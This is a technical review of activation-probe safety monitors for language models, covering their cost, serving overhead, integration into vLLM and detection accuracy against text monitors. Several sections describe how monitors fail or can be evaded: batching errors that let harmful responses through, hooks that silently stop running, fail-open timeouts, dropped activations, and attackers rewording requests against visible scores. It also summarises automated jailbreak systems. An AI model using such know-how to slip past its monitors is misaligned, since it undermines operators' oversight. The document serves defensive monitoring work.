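In the 2025 Anthropic study *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues examined how large a separate classifier would have to be to match a monitor that needs little extra compute. They trained detectors, including one made by retraining a model's final layer, to recognise prompts seeking information about biological weapons. The training set had about 70,000 prompts written by Claude models, half of them harmful, many disguised with ciphers, other languages or jailbreak templates. The harmful test prompts included about 4,000 disguised questions, some with disguises absent from training, and 2,500 prompts that had drawn harmful responses from a model during an earlier red-teaming exercise, in which people tried to break its safeguards.

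For comparison, the researchers trained four separate classifiers from the Claude 3 Sonnet family. These cost about 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much to run as the family's largest model, which served as the model being monitored. The researchers compared all the detectors at false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, the range that matters for a live product.

| Method | Added compute | Separate classifier with similar performance |
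|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the mean of all tokens | 0.1% (illustrative) | Worse than the 0.6% classifier |
| Linear probe with a moving average | 0.1% (illustrative) | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Linear probe after an added question | 3% | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% (illustrative) | The 25% classifier |

The first two probes use the same amount of compute and were both trained on the average of a prompt's activations. They differ only in how they combine the scores for a new prompt. Using the peak of a moving average instead of the plain mean moved the probe from below the weakest classifier to above one that uses 2% as much compute as the main model.

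A retrained copy of the model's last layer does about as well as a classifier that needs six times as much computation. Cunningham and colleagues trained the copy to complete a sentence on whether the dialogue was harmful, so the only new computation was running that layer and processing the sentence. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear improvement, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from the large model underneath rather than the extra training.

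The researchers used round, illustrative compute figures instead of the true ones because Anthropic keeps the architecture of its models confidential. Their figure of 0.1% for a linear probe on a single layer looks high. The same kind of probe on Beam would need 5,120 weights and about 10,000 operations per token, or 0.00002% of the model's arithmetic. The relative overhead of the added question is harder to estimate because it depends on the length of the prompt. A question of 150 tokens adds 15% to a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 1.5% to one of 10,000.

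Both methods that add a question can also delay the response, because the main model has to process the extra text. A small separate classifier need not cause any delay while the model processes the prompt, since it can read the prompt in parallel. Once the model starts to write, a probe has the advantage, because it can score each token as the model produces it, while a separate classifier needs at least one pass of its own to judge the same token. Cunningham and colleagues tested only prompts, partly because prompts make up the vast majority of the tokens the model processes.

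Cunningham and colleagues caution that the red-teamers who wrote the attacks were targeting other classifiers on other models and knew nothing about these detectors. Someone who attacked a probe directly might do better against it than against a separate classifier, because the probe is part of the model under attack. They call for adaptive testing, in which attackers can adjust to the defence, before anyone deploys these methods. They also note that longer training could improve the small classifiers. The result "as good as a classifier of 25%" therefore comes from a fixed set of attacks and one family of baselines, and it may not hold for an operator who has a well-trained small classifier and faces determined attackers.

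### Why a live server loses more than the arithmetic suggests

Kramár and colleagues make the usual argument that a probe needs little extra computation because it reuses activations the model has already produced. This is correct, but it largely leaves out the work of the server, which has to collect those activations, score them and return the result while dozens of people wait for their next token.

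Alfano and colleagues measured this with Beam running on four NVIDIA B300 GPUs. They used AgentX, a benchmark of agent workloads, and simulated between 1 and 64 simultaneous users, with two 20-minute runs at each setting. The probe either shared one of the four GPUs or had a fifth to itself. In both set-ups, the user's software released a token only after the probe's score for it had arrived. These are the results for 64 users, with the per-GPU row worked out from the other figures:

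| | No probe | Probe on a shared GPU | Probe on a fifth GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs in use | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Change in total output throughput | – | −4.8% | −0.6% |
| Change in throughput per GPU | – | −4.8% | about −20% |
| Median time for a whole response | 3.16 s | 3.72 s | 3.50 s |

With the shared GPU, the median time to the first token also rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. The 4.8% loss is about 3,200 times the loss predicted from the operation count. It was probably not the worst case, since Alfano and colleagues put the loss at up to 8% across different numbers of users.

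The 0.6% figure in the abstract is the least informative number in the table. It is too small to distinguish from zero, because throughput drifted by as much as 1.4% in control runs without a probe. An operator with a fixed number of GPUs would also get considerably more output by running the probe on a shared GPU than by giving it its own. Even with its own GPU, the probe made the median response 11% slower.

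Part of the gap between the calculated and measured overhead comes from moving data. At two bytes per number, the 5,120 activations for one token take up about 10 kilobytes. For 64 users each receiving one token, the total is still only about 650 kilobytes. But Beam's server handles prompts in blocks of up to 16,384 tokens, and the activations for a full block take up about 168 megabytes. If the probe has its own GPU, the server has to send all of this data to that GPU.

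When the probe shares a GPU with Beam, scheduling can also slow Beam down, even though the probe is a much smaller job. The server splits each layer of Beam across all four GPUs, which must combine their partial results before the next layer can start. If the probe keeps one GPU busy for a moment, the other three may have to wait for it.

The third cause is the decision to hold back each token until the monitor has scored it. A recurrent probe has to process the whole prompt before it can score the first token of the reply, so the user sees nothing until it has done both. Holding tokens back can improve one common measure of speed, the time between tokens, because several tokens may arrive together after a pause, but the user still waits longer for the complete answer. An asynchronous monitor would avoid this delay.

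Alfano and colleagues did not measure these causes separately, but comparing their two set-ups gives some indication of their effects. Moving the probe to its own GPU removed nearly all of the lost throughput, but about 60% of the added response time remained (0.34 of 0.56 seconds). Competition for the shared GPU therefore probably explains most of the lost throughput, and copying and waiting explain much of the delay. Several copies of the model might also be able to share one scoring GPU, which would spread the hardware cost, since the probe's arithmetic would use little of the GPU's capacity. The benchmark gave each copy its own scoring GPU, so it did not test whether data could move fast enough for sharing to work.

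Other operators may see quite different numbers, because the benchmark used long agent conversations, a particular server configuration and very fast GPUs. A chatbot with short prompts would have less data to move at the start of each reply, but the wait for each token would make up a larger share of the time a short answer takes.

### A vendor's price comparison

Goodfire, a company that builds tools for reading the internals of AI models, reports in *Training and deploying production cyber monitors on Kimi K3* (October 2026) that its internal monitors cost about $185 per million exchanges. It puts the cost of having a language model read the text instead at about $200,000, roughly 1,080 times as much.

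This is a vendor's claim about its own product. Alfano and colleagues note that Goodfire has described its integration but not released it openly, so other groups can't simply rerun the comparison. Given the arithmetic above, the internal monitor is surely cheaper, but the ratio depends heavily on which text monitor it is compared with. At $200,000 per million exchanges, the text monitor costs 20 cents per exchange, enough to pay for 100,000 tokens at $2 per million tokens. The comparison therefore assumes long exchanges, an expensive text monitor, or both. It also assumes that the operator would otherwise have that monitor read every exchange. With a text monitor that cost a tenth as much, the ratio would fall to about 108.

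The total cost also depends on what happens after the internal monitor flags an exchange. If the operator passed just 1% of exchanges to the same text monitor for a second check, those checks would cost $2,000 per million exchanges, more than ten times the cost of the internal monitor. In such a system, the probe's false-positive rate affects the total cost far more than the computation needed to run it.

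### Costs before the first request

A price per exchange usually leaves out the work of building the monitor. To train the Iris probe, Alfano and colleagues used 52,387 conversations containing about 1.04 million labelled chunks and 2.1 billion tokens. Labelling was costly because a language model had to answer a series of policy questions about each chunk, with extra ones where it was unsure. The researchers also had to obtain many of the conversations, including some from an automated system that repeatedly attacked models to produce realistic misuse.

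A smaller training set would save money but reduce accuracy. Detection was still improving at a million chunks. With only 10,000 chunks, the recurrent probe did no better than the simpler MLP, and it needed a lot of labelled data to outperform it. A general-purpose text monitor can start with much less labelled data because the operator can write the policy into its prompt, but the operator still needs some labelled examples to set a threshold.

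After labelling, the developer has to run the monitored model over the training data to collect its activations. For Beam, one pass over 2.1 billion tokens takes about 10²⁰ operations. Training the probe for four passes over the data takes less than 2 × 10¹⁶ operations, over 5,000 times fewer, if each training step takes three times as many operations as scoring, a common rule of thumb. Collecting activations at this scale is feasible, at least for a team with the right software. Goodfire's *interpretability infra at frontier scale*, published in February 2026, reports collecting 3 billion activations overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking, another large model.

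The developer can store the activations or recompute them each time they are needed. At 10 kilobytes per token, one layer of activations for the Iris training set would take up about 22 terabytes. Alfano and colleagues compared three layers, which would take up about 65 terabytes. They also tried 648 combinations of design and training settings, and rerunning Beam for each one would cost far more than the disks. The trade-off is worse for a probe that reads every layer, because each layer adds to the storage needed. During live use, storage is a smaller problem for a recurrent probe, whose running state is 128 numbers per conversation.

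The developer has to repeat some of this work after updating the model. The labels can be reused because they describe the text, not the model that produced it. Some of the Iris training conversations came from other models, and Alfano and colleagues ran them through Beam. But the activations change with the model, so training a new probe requires another pass over the data. A text monitor avoids this step, because a change inside the main model doesn't alter the format of what it reads. If the policy changes, or the operator wants to detect a new kind of harm, the probe also needs new labels.

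Whether collecting activations to train a probe is worthwhile depends on traffic. Collecting them for 2.1 billion tokens takes as much compute as the model would use to serve that many tokens. A text classifier with a 25% overhead would use the same amount while monitoring about 8.5 billion tokens. A service that handles 10 billion tokens a day would therefore make up for the compute spent on collection in less than a day. A service that handles 10 million a day would need more than two years, and would probably have replaced the model by then. A small operator would do better with a smaller training set, a probe that someone else has trained for the same model, or an ordinary text classifier.

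## What does it take to install a monitor in a serving system?

Once a probe is trained, someone has to connect it to the server that runs the model. In a notebook, this takes a few lines of code. The researcher attaches a hook, a function that runs whenever a chosen layer finishes. Because the notebook runs one text at a time, row 5 of the layer's output is always token 5 of that text. A live server handles dozens of requests together and uses shortcuts that can give the hook the wrong data or stop it from running. Undercurrent, the library behind the toxicity example in the first section, tries to make the same probe work in both settings, and Khatri's description of it is a good guide to what can go wrong.

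### Matching rows to requests

Serving engines such as vLLM use continuous batching, which lets requests join and leave between steps. At each step, the engine combines the work that is ready into one table of activations, with a row for each token. Some rows come from new prompts, and each reply in progress usually adds one. The engine splits long prompts into chunks and processes them over several steps.

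Suppose three requests share a step (counting rows and positions from zero):

| Rows | Request | Tokens already processed | Positions in this step | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, with a 5-token prompt | 7 | 7 | Third token of the reply |
| 1–4 | B, with a 10-token prompt | 4 | 4–7 | Middle of the prompt |
| 5–7 | C, with a 3-token prompt | 0 | 0–2 | The whole prompt |

Undercurrent works out this table again at every step. It goes through the requests in the engine's order and, for the row with index $\ell$ within a request, computes

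$$\text{row} = \text{offset} + \ell, \qquad \text{position} = c + \ell$$

Here the offset is the number of rows that earlier requests take up, and $c$ is the number of this request's tokens that the engine has already processed. Positions at or above the prompt's length belong to the reply. Row 7 has an offset of 5 and $\ell = 2$, so it holds position 2 of request C, the last token of C's prompt, which many prompt probes read.

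By the next step, A has finished. B's last two prompt tokens move into rows 0 and 1, and C's first reply token goes into row 2, which belonged to B in the previous step. A monitor that kept a running average for each row would now add C's score to B's history.

LMSM, the framework presented in *Language Model Security Modules* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), stores each monitor's running state under the request's identifier and clears it for every new request. When the researchers removed these two safeguards, ordinary batching let through 878 responses to HarmBench, a set of harmful prompts, that the same monitor otherwise refused. Mixing up requests can also give a harmless user a refusal meant for someone else. With both safeguards in place, the researchers found no such errors in more than 37,000 tests.

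When many prompts share an opening, the engine can reuse its earlier work on it. The reused tokens get no row, so a monitor that averages over the whole prompt may get only the new part. LMSM avoids this problem by reading the prompt at its last token, which vLLM always computes. A recurrent probe would need to save its state along with the reused opening.

### Hooks that read the wrong data

Engines also merge small operations to save time. Normally, each layer adds its adjustment to the residual stream before passing it on. In vLLM's version of Llama and similar models, each layer passes on the running total and its latest adjustment separately, and the next layer adds them. Khatri warns that a simple hook will pick up only the adjustment.

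This mistake is easy to make. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) includes sample code for Llama-3.1-8B that takes the first of the two lists, which is the adjustment in the versions of vLLM that Khatri describes. The code also keeps only the last row of the table, which works for a single prompt but in the example above would monitor C and ignore A and B. Neither error would necessarily cause a crash. Both lists contain 4,096 numbers per token, so the probe would still return a score between 0 and 1, but the score would be meaningless.

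Adding the two lists solves this. *VERS* (2026), a paper on steering reasoning models, also adds them in vLLM. In models that route each token through several "expert" subnetworks, it does so only after the layer has combined their outputs. Undercurrent copies the sum because vLLM soon overwrites both lists. It raises an error if a layer returns anything unexpected. Before each release, a test compares Undercurrent's readings in vLLM with those in Hugging Face Transformers, a common research library, and allows a relative error of at most 0.1%. The test would catch a monitor that read the adjustment by mistake, because the error would be around 100%.

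Even the right data will differ slightly from the notebook's, because GPU programs can add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes, which affects the rounding. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 768 probes on three open models and tested them with other batch sizes and number formats. Only 0.076% of verdicts on prompts changed. During replies, 2.8% changed, mostly because rounding had led the model to write different words. Where the words stayed the same, at most 0.15% changed. The tasks, sentiment and spam detection, were simple, but rounding looks like a minor problem compared with reading the wrong list.

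### Hooks that never run

A GPU runs a model as a long series of small programs, which the CPU normally launches one by one. To save time, engines record the series once, as a CUDA graph, and replay it with a single command. *CoRun* (2026), a paper on reproducible inference, explains that engines record graphs for certain batch sizes and pad smaller batches to fit, so a step with 31 tokens might run with an empty 32nd row.

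Replaying a graph repeats only the recorded GPU work. A Python hook isn't part of that work, so it doesn't run, and the server may not report a problem. Engines commonly use graphs for decode but not for prefill, so a naive hook could score every prompt without scoring any of the replies.

The easy fix is to turn the graphs off and run in "eager" mode, as Undercurrent requires, but this can be very slow. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) tested two research tools that run this way, using each to modify one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. NNsight increased the average time between tokens by 154% compared with ordinary vLLM, and TransformerLens increased it by 443%. The paper's own system builds the extra operation into the graph, and its slowdown was 1.2%.

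A monitor inside the graph can still fail without anyone noticing. To detect this, Zhang and colleagues' system, LMSM, writes the current step number into GPU memory whenever it captures activations. If the number is out of date, LMSM treats this as a sign that the capture did not run and sends the user a fixed refusal.

### Several GPUs and a moving target

When a server splits each layer across several GPUs, as Beam's does, a hook on one GPU may read only a partial result, while hooks on all of them may collect the same result several times. In Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, the team ran Kimi K2 Thinking on eight GPUs and read the residual stream just after the GPUs had combined their results, so they didn't have to assemble the partial results themselves.

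Khatri has validated Undercurrent's vLLM adapter with only one model worker, the process that runs the model on a GPU. A check prevents the adapter from starting with more than one worker unless the operator overrides it.

The adapter also depends on undocumented parts of vLLM, which the engine's developers may change at any time. It accepts only vLLM version 0.28 and needs an internal component, the V1 model runner. As of November 2026, *vLLM Hook v1* needs the V2 runner instead, so an operator cannot simply install both in the same engine. LMSM supports version 0.19 and refused to start in all 11 unsupported configurations that Zhang and colleagues tried. A monitor that refuses to start after an upgrade is a nuisance, but it would be worse if the upgrade changed what a layer returns without the operator noticing.

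### Inline or asynchronous

An operator sets up Undercurrent with a text file that lists which layers and tokens to read, which probe scores them, and whether the probe runs inline or asynchronously. In one of Khatri's examples, an inline probe checks the last prompt token at layer 16, and an asynchronous probe reads every second token of the reply at layers 4, 8 and 12.

Inline probes delay each step by approximately

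$$\Delta \approx \sum_{e} m_e\,(t_c + t_{p,e})$$

where $m_e$ is the number of activations that probe $e$ reads in the step, $t_c$ is the time needed to copy one activation to the CPU, and $t_{p,e}$ is the time the probe takes to score it. The size of the model doesn't appear in the formula, but the number of users does, through $m_e$, because each active request adds at least one row.

Khatri's timings come only from GPT-2 on a laptop CPU, with one request at a time. Eight small neural-network probes took about 160 microseconds each, which added 1.28 milliseconds to a step of about 47 milliseconds, or 2.7%. If a step took 7 milliseconds on a GPU, the same 1.28 milliseconds would be 18% of it. With 32 users, and assuming that the library scored one row after another, the delay would grow to about 41 milliseconds, nearly six times as long as the step. This rough projection suggests that a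 busy server should score all the rows together on the GPU, as LMSM does.

An inline probe also stops generation slightly later in vLLM than in a notebook. The engine schedules a whole step before it checks for cancelled requests, so Khatri expects at least one extra token after the probe flags a response, and a few under heavy load. If the engine runs in a separate process, the probe's score can arrive up to one step later. To keep those extra tokens from the user, the operator has to hold back the text until the score arrives, as Alfano and colleagues did in the benchmark described earlier. LMSM holds back the whole response until the model has finished, which is safe but prevents the user from seeing the reply as the model writes it.

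The Undercurrent library gives each request its own copy of an asynchronous probe and its own queue, which holds 32 entries by default. One thread at a time processes the entries in order. If an inline probe cancels the request, the asynchronous probe still processes the entries left in its queue, for up to 30 seconds by default, so the operator gets a verdict on what the model wrote before the cancellation.

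### When the monitor is slow or broken

Undercurrent normally waits until an inline probe finishes. The operator can set a time limit instead, and must then choose whether the monitor fails open, which lets the response continue unchecked, or fails closed, which cancels it. Khatri recommends failing open for quality checks and failing closed where unchecked output would be worse than a truncated answer. In vLLM, a wait of up to 250 milliseconds holds up every request in the batch, including those the probe isn't checking, so the documentation advises against time limits when many users share the server.

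A probe that repeatedly times out would cause this delay each time. After five consecutive timeouts or errors, counted across requests, a "circuit breaker" removes the time limit, logs a warning and reports a flag. This is a risk for an operator who chose to fail closed, because without the limit a slow probe no longer cancels anything and can hold up the server for as long as it runs.

LMSM is stricter and refuses a request whenever monitoring fails. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 416 requests by removing the capture step while the server was running or by discarding single readings, and all 416 received the fixed refusal. But this means a bug in the monitor can take the whole service down, and an attacker who found a way to trigger the bug could do this on purpose. Zhang and colleagues' threat model excludes attacks that only make a service unavailable.

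Asynchronous monitors fail differently, by falling behind the model. Khatri tested this with a probe that took 100 milliseconds per activation, about twice as long as GPT-2 took to write a token. The queue held only four entries, and each run offered the probe 1,008 activations.

| When the queue is full | Median time to the last token | Activations scored | Activations lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| (No probe) | 2.96 s | – | – |
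| Discard the oldest | 2.67 s | 479 | 529 |
| Discard the newest | 2.69 s | 503 | 505 |
| Make the model wait | 5.96 s | 1,008 | 0 |

The times below 2.96 seconds are probably noise, since a probe should not make a model faster. Both discard policies avoided delaying the user but lost the activations for about half of the reply. A harmful passage of ten tokens could easily lose enough of its activations to stay below the threshold. The default policy, which discards the oldest activations, therefore suits a dashboard better than a safety check. Waiting kept all the activations, but the model took twice as long.

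### Moving the work onto the GPU

*Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, getting large amounts of internal data out of a model without slowing it down. Its system, DMI-Lib, adds a small copying operation to the CUDA graph. At each chosen point, this operation copies the activations into a reserved block of GPU memory and writes a short record of their location. While the model keeps running, a CPU thread watches for these records, collects the data, and attaches the request identifiers that the server listed before the step began.

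On an H100 GPU, with 224 to 280 capture points in the model, DMI-Lib slowed batch jobs by 0.4% to 6.8%, while ordinary Python hooks slowed them by 34% to 60%. DMI-Lib slowed live requests in vLLM by about 6% on average when reading every layer. In a test on a small model, replacing the GPU-side copying with Python callbacks raised the overhead during decode from 5% to 64%, so most of DMI-Lib's advantage seems to come from keeping the work inside the graph.

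DMI-Lib is limited by the bandwidth between GPU and CPU. With 325 capture points, including full attention patterns, prompt processing became roughly seven to eight times slower. By default, the model waits so that no data is lost. DMI-Lib can instead stop recording some requests, which reduced the overhead in one test from 692% to 56%. Undercurrent's queue involves the same choice, except that it drops scattered activations rather than selected requests. One of DMI-Lib's built-in rules drops the newest requests first, so a safety monitor would miss them when the server was busiest. A probe that reads a single layer would rarely come near the bandwidth limit.

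Yu and colleagues also found vLLM Hook too slow to use. The median wait for the first token was 152 to 252 milliseconds, compared with 12 to 34 milliseconds for plain vLLM. But they tested the earlier version, and *vLLM Hook v1* now keeps the CUDA graphs by default.

DMI-Lib delivers data but does not evaluate it, and Zhang and colleagues note that the operator must decide whether to hold the output until a verdict arrives. Undercurrent produces verdicts and can cancel output, but it uses the slow method of capturing activations. OrigaMI and LMSM compute scores on the GPU, so only small results have to leave it.

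| System | vLLM version | Keeps CUDA graphs | Several GPUs | Effect on the response | Measured overhead on a GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undercurrent (Khatri) | 0.28 | No | Not validated | Can cancel it | None published |
| DMI-Lib (Yu and colleagues) | 0.17 | Yes | Yes | None | About 6% for live requests |
| OrigaMI (Blum and colleagues) | 0.11 | Yes | Yes | Can steer it | 1.84% of throughput on average |
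| LMSM (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.19 | Yes | No | Can refuse or end it | At most 4% of throughput |

The overheads are not directly comparable, because the systems did different amounts of work on different models. The OrigaMI figure is an average over nine applications, most of which modify activations as well as reading them. Still, several independent groups have kept the overhead to a few per cent, so the main obstacle now looks like compatibility rather than speed. None of the four combines graphs, several GPUs and a tested way to block output, although Alfano and colleagues' set-up in another engine, SGLang, used several GPUs and held back unscored tokens.

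OrigaMI also lets an operator switch monitors on and off in microseconds. Without such a feature, Blum and colleagues had to restart the server. Restarting took 28 seconds for an 8-billion-parameter model and 60 seconds for larger ones, and it erased the stored computation for requests in progress.

### Who can install one

A company that downloads an open-weight model and serves it on its own GPUs can install a probe for its own rules, even if the model's developer never planned for one. Zhang and colleagues designed LMSM with such companies in mind.

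A customer who uses a closed model through an API can't install an internal monitor, because the API returns text and sometimes token probabilities, but no activations. A customer who uses an open model on somebody else's managed service can't either, unless the host allows changes to the engine. These customers can run a text monitor or ask the provider for scores. Returning scores would be technically simple, and Undercurrent includes a sample server that sends the probe's verdict with the reply. But a provider may have good reason to refuse, because an attacker who could see the score for each attempt could keep rewording a harmful request until the score fell below the threshold.

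### What activation logs reveal

Activations come from what users write, so an operator who stores them still holds user data after deleting the text. DMI-Lib can save raw activations in a database together with request identifiers. This is useful for research and audits, but anyone with access to the database could later run a new probe on old conversations, perhaps for a trait users didn't know anyone would look for. They might not even need a probe, since Anthropic has trained language models to answer questions about their own activations in ordinary language. It is uncertain whether such a model could recover private details from a log, but it would be unwise to treat stored activations as anonymous.

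Undercurrent's logs record the shape and number format of the activations, but not their values. By default, the library removes prompt text before it sends reports to another server. Khatri's documentation advises operators to tell users what they monitor, delete records they no longer need, and not infer sensitive personal traits.

Storage may limit which activations operators keep. In Goodfire's project, one layer of activations for 3 billion tokens took up about 33 terabytes after compression. At that rate, a service that handles 10 billion tokens a day would add about 110 terabytes daily. Keeping only flagged conversations would save most of the space, but many of those would be from harmless users flagged by mistake.

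## How well do internal monitors detect harm compared with text monitors?

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compares how well probes and text monitors detect "high-stakes" interactions, in which a model's words or actions could have serious real-world consequences. Typical examples are medical and investment advice. A high-stakes conversation need not be harmful, as when someone asks a chatbot about chest pain. But detecting these conversations is like detecting harm, because both usually depend on the whole context and not on a few telltale words.

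### Synthetic training data and unfamiliar tests

GPT-4o wrote the roughly 8,000 training examples. It generated pairs of situations, one with high stakes and one with low, and wrote messages that people in those situations might send, varying the language, length and tone. Early examples were too easy to classify from particular words, so the researchers trained a simple word-counting classifier and removed the examples it classified most easily. They then trained probes on activations from layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B.

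The test examples came from six existing datasets, including medical records, mental-health posts, chatbot requests and attempts in several languages to provoke harmful answers. GPT-4o labelled these as well. The researchers dropped the cases it labelled ambiguous and kept equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes examples. They compared the probes with text monitors built from open models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They prompted some of these models for a verdict without further training and fine-tuned others on the same synthetic examples as the probes.

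The best probes had a mean AUROC of about 0.91, roughly the same as text monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The strongest text monitor was a prompted copy of Llama-3.3-70B, the same model whose activations the probes read. The size of its lead over the probes is unclear because its mean AUROC is 0.929 in one appendix and 0.970 in another.

The gap is clearer when few false alarms are acceptable. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the prompted 70B model caught 55%. Neither would be enough as the only safeguard in a product where every alarm interrupts a user. McKenzie and colleagues recommend using probes as a first filter.

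The probe needs about 16,000 operations per token, while an 8-billion-parameter text monitor needs about 16 billion. This is the paper's headline millionfold reduction in computation. Against the 70B model, the factor is about 8.5 million. The serving benchmarks showed that the saving on a live server is smaller than these counts imply, but it is still large enough that many operators would accept a 12-percentage-point loss in recall.

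The averages hide large differences between datasets. On the multilingual attacks, the probes did better than every text monitor except the 70B model. On the mental-health posts, they did worse than nearly all of them, and the researchers don't know why. The probes did far better than a classifier that used only word statistics, so they had learned more than a list of alarming words. Single words could still mislead them. One probe flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, but stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted "emergency". A request for instructions on harassing people scored lower when it followed a request for a Barcelona itinerary. These examples come from about 100 prompts that the researchers wrote to make the probe fail, so they don't indicate how often such mistakes happen in ordinary use.

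In a summary of the work, McKenzie and colleagues report that 32 labelled examples from the target setting raised the probes' mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and that 256 raised it above 0.97, higher than any text monitor they tried. Probes trained on both synthetic data and target examples beat probes trained on the target examples alone.

This may also explain why the probes that Tillman and Mossing tested could outperform prompting. McKenzie and colleagues point out that Tillman and Mossing trained their probes on real data that was closer to their test data. McKenzie and colleagues also say their own prompted monitors were harder to beat because they had put a lot of work into the prompts.

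### Why a high AUROC can hide poor detection

A probe with a high AUROC, 0.91, still missed more than half of the harmful cases at a 1% false-positive rate. An invented example shows how this can happen. Monitor X scores 60% of harmful cases above every harmless one and scores the other 40% no differently from harmless cases. Monitor Y scores every harmful case above 60% of the harmless ones, but no differently from the other 40%. Both have an AUROC of 0.80, but at a 1% false-positive rate X catches about 60% of harmful cases and Y catches about 2.5%.

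| | Monitor X | Monitor Y |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Recall at 1% false positives | 60.4% | 2.5% |
| Recall at 40% false positives | 76% | 100% |
| Partial AUROC up to 10% false positives | 0.80 | 0.54 |

X and Y have the same AUROC, but X is useful for interrupting live conversations, while Y is nearly useless for that purpose. Y is better as a filter that can pass 40% of harmless traffic to a second check.

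Partial AUROC avoids much of this problem by ignoring the false-positive rates that an operator would never accept. Plot recall against the false-positive rate, and let $A$ be the area under the curve from 0 up to a limit $\alpha$. A perfect monitor would have an area of $\alpha$, and guessing would give $\alpha^2/2$. Alfano and colleagues rescale the area so that guessing again scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1:

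$$\text{pAUROC} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{A - \alpha^2/2}{\alpha - \alpha^2/2}\right)$$

The partial AUROC covers false positive rates from 0 to $\alpha$, which is set at 0.1. Monitor Y's recall rises steadily from 0 to 25% over that range, so $A = 0.0125$ and the partial AUROC is 0.54.

The rescaled partial AUROC is easier to interpret when converted to average recall. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a partial AUROC of $p$ corresponds to an average recall of $1.9p - 0.9$ across false-positive rates from 0 to 10%. A value of 0.80 means an average recall of 62%, and 0.90 means 81%.

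The LessWrong post *training deliberative monitors for black box scheming*, which is about text monitors for AI agents, allows a false alarm rate of up to 20%, so its values can't be compared directly with those of Alfano and colleagues, who use a different limit. Even a 10% limit is high for a monitor that interrupts users. An operator who can tolerate only one false alarm in a thousand should look at recall at that rate.

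### A million labelled chunks

Alfano and colleagues made the most detailed comparison so far, using the Iris Cyber Probe. Cyber misuse is hard to detect because defenders and attackers often ask for the same things. For example, a network scan can be part of a routine security check or the start of a break-in.

About half of the training conversations came from deployment data and about a third from an automated attack system. The data vendors Gray Swan and Handshake supplied the rest. In the attack system, one language model pursues a harmful or harmless goal by talking to another that has tools. The attacker can send messages, alter what a tool returns, or rewind the conversation and try a different approach. Against Beam, the system achieved 84% of 100 harmful goals with up to 256 attempts per goal, compared with 54% for PAIR, an older automated method.

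The labels apply to chunks rather than whole conversations, because a conversation with a harmful goal may also contain refusals or innocent work. The language-model judge worked through a branching chart of policy questions and could follow more than one branch where it was unsure. It labelled a chunk only if every branch it followed led to the same verdict. Because one chunk can contain both a harmful command and the reasoning before it, a probe alarm during the reasoning, before the model has run anything, counts as a correct detection.

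Within each chunk, training uses the softmax-weighted loss from *Constitutional Classifiers++*, but with $\tau = 0.1$ instead of 1. A token whose logit is 0.5 higher than another's therefore gets about 150 times as much weight in the loss.

In the matched comparisons mentioned earlier, probes trained on chunk labels found harmful requests and harmful assistance much better than probes trained on whole-conversation labels, but ranked whole conversations slightly worse. In the first pair, the partial AUROC for finding harmful requests was 0.900 with chunk labels and 0.641 with conversation labels, which corresponds to average recall of 81% and 32%. For harmful assistance, the partial AUROC was 0.863 and 0.614. For ranking whole conversations, the scores were 0.947 and 0.958. Two more pairs with different learning rates showed the same pattern. A likely reason is that training on conversation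 labels doesn't penalize a probe for keeping its score high after a harmful request, even while the model is refusing.

### Iris against three text monitors

The text monitors in the study were Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each received the cyber policy in its prompt, read the conversation up to the end of a chunk, and scored the chunk from 0 to 100.

Every monitor had one threshold for user requests and another for the model's assistance. Alfano and colleagues first set the two thresholds so that each flagged the same small share of harmless chunks in the validation data. They then moved both by the same amount until the monitor raised an alarm in at most 5% of harmless validation conversations, and repeated this for a limit of 1%. After that, the thresholds stayed fixed, as they would in live use.

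The test set had 6,282 conversations, of which 2,828 contained harm.

| | Harmful chunks caught, 1% setting | Harmful chunks caught, 5% setting | Harmless chunks flagged, 5% setting | Harmful conversations caught, 1% setting | Harmful conversations caught, 5% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Cyber Probe | 65.0% | 93.1% | 10.8% | 80.2% | 94.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 27.7% | 72.7% | 7.2% | 64.9% | 92.6% |
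| GLM-5.3 Flash | 36.8% | 60.6% | 5.1% | 73.3% | 90.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 13.9% | 52.0% | 3.5% | 40.1% | 85.8% |

The headline comparison, 93.1% against 72.7%, makes the probe look somewhat better than it is, because at those thresholds the probe also flagged more harmless chunks than Kimi K3 did. Nearly all of these false alarms were in conversations that contained harm elsewhere. The probe flagged 21.0% of the harmless chunks in such conversations and 0.80% of the chunks in entirely harmless ones. When Alfano and colleagues read some of the flagged chunks, many appeared to contain harm that the labelling had missed.

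However, looser thresholds explain only part of the probe's lead. Over the same range of false-positive rates, the probe caught an average of 78% of harmful chunks and Kimi K3 caught 58% (partial AUROC of 0.884 and 0.781). At the 1% setting, the probe and GLM-5.3 Flash flagged almost the same share of harmless chunks (1.59% and 1.57%), but the probe caught 65.0% of the harmful ones and GLM-5.3 Flash caught 36.8%.

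A 65.0% detection rate means that an operator who can accept alarms in only 1% of harmless conversations would miss 35% of the harmful chunks, even with the best-performing kind of monitor in the study.

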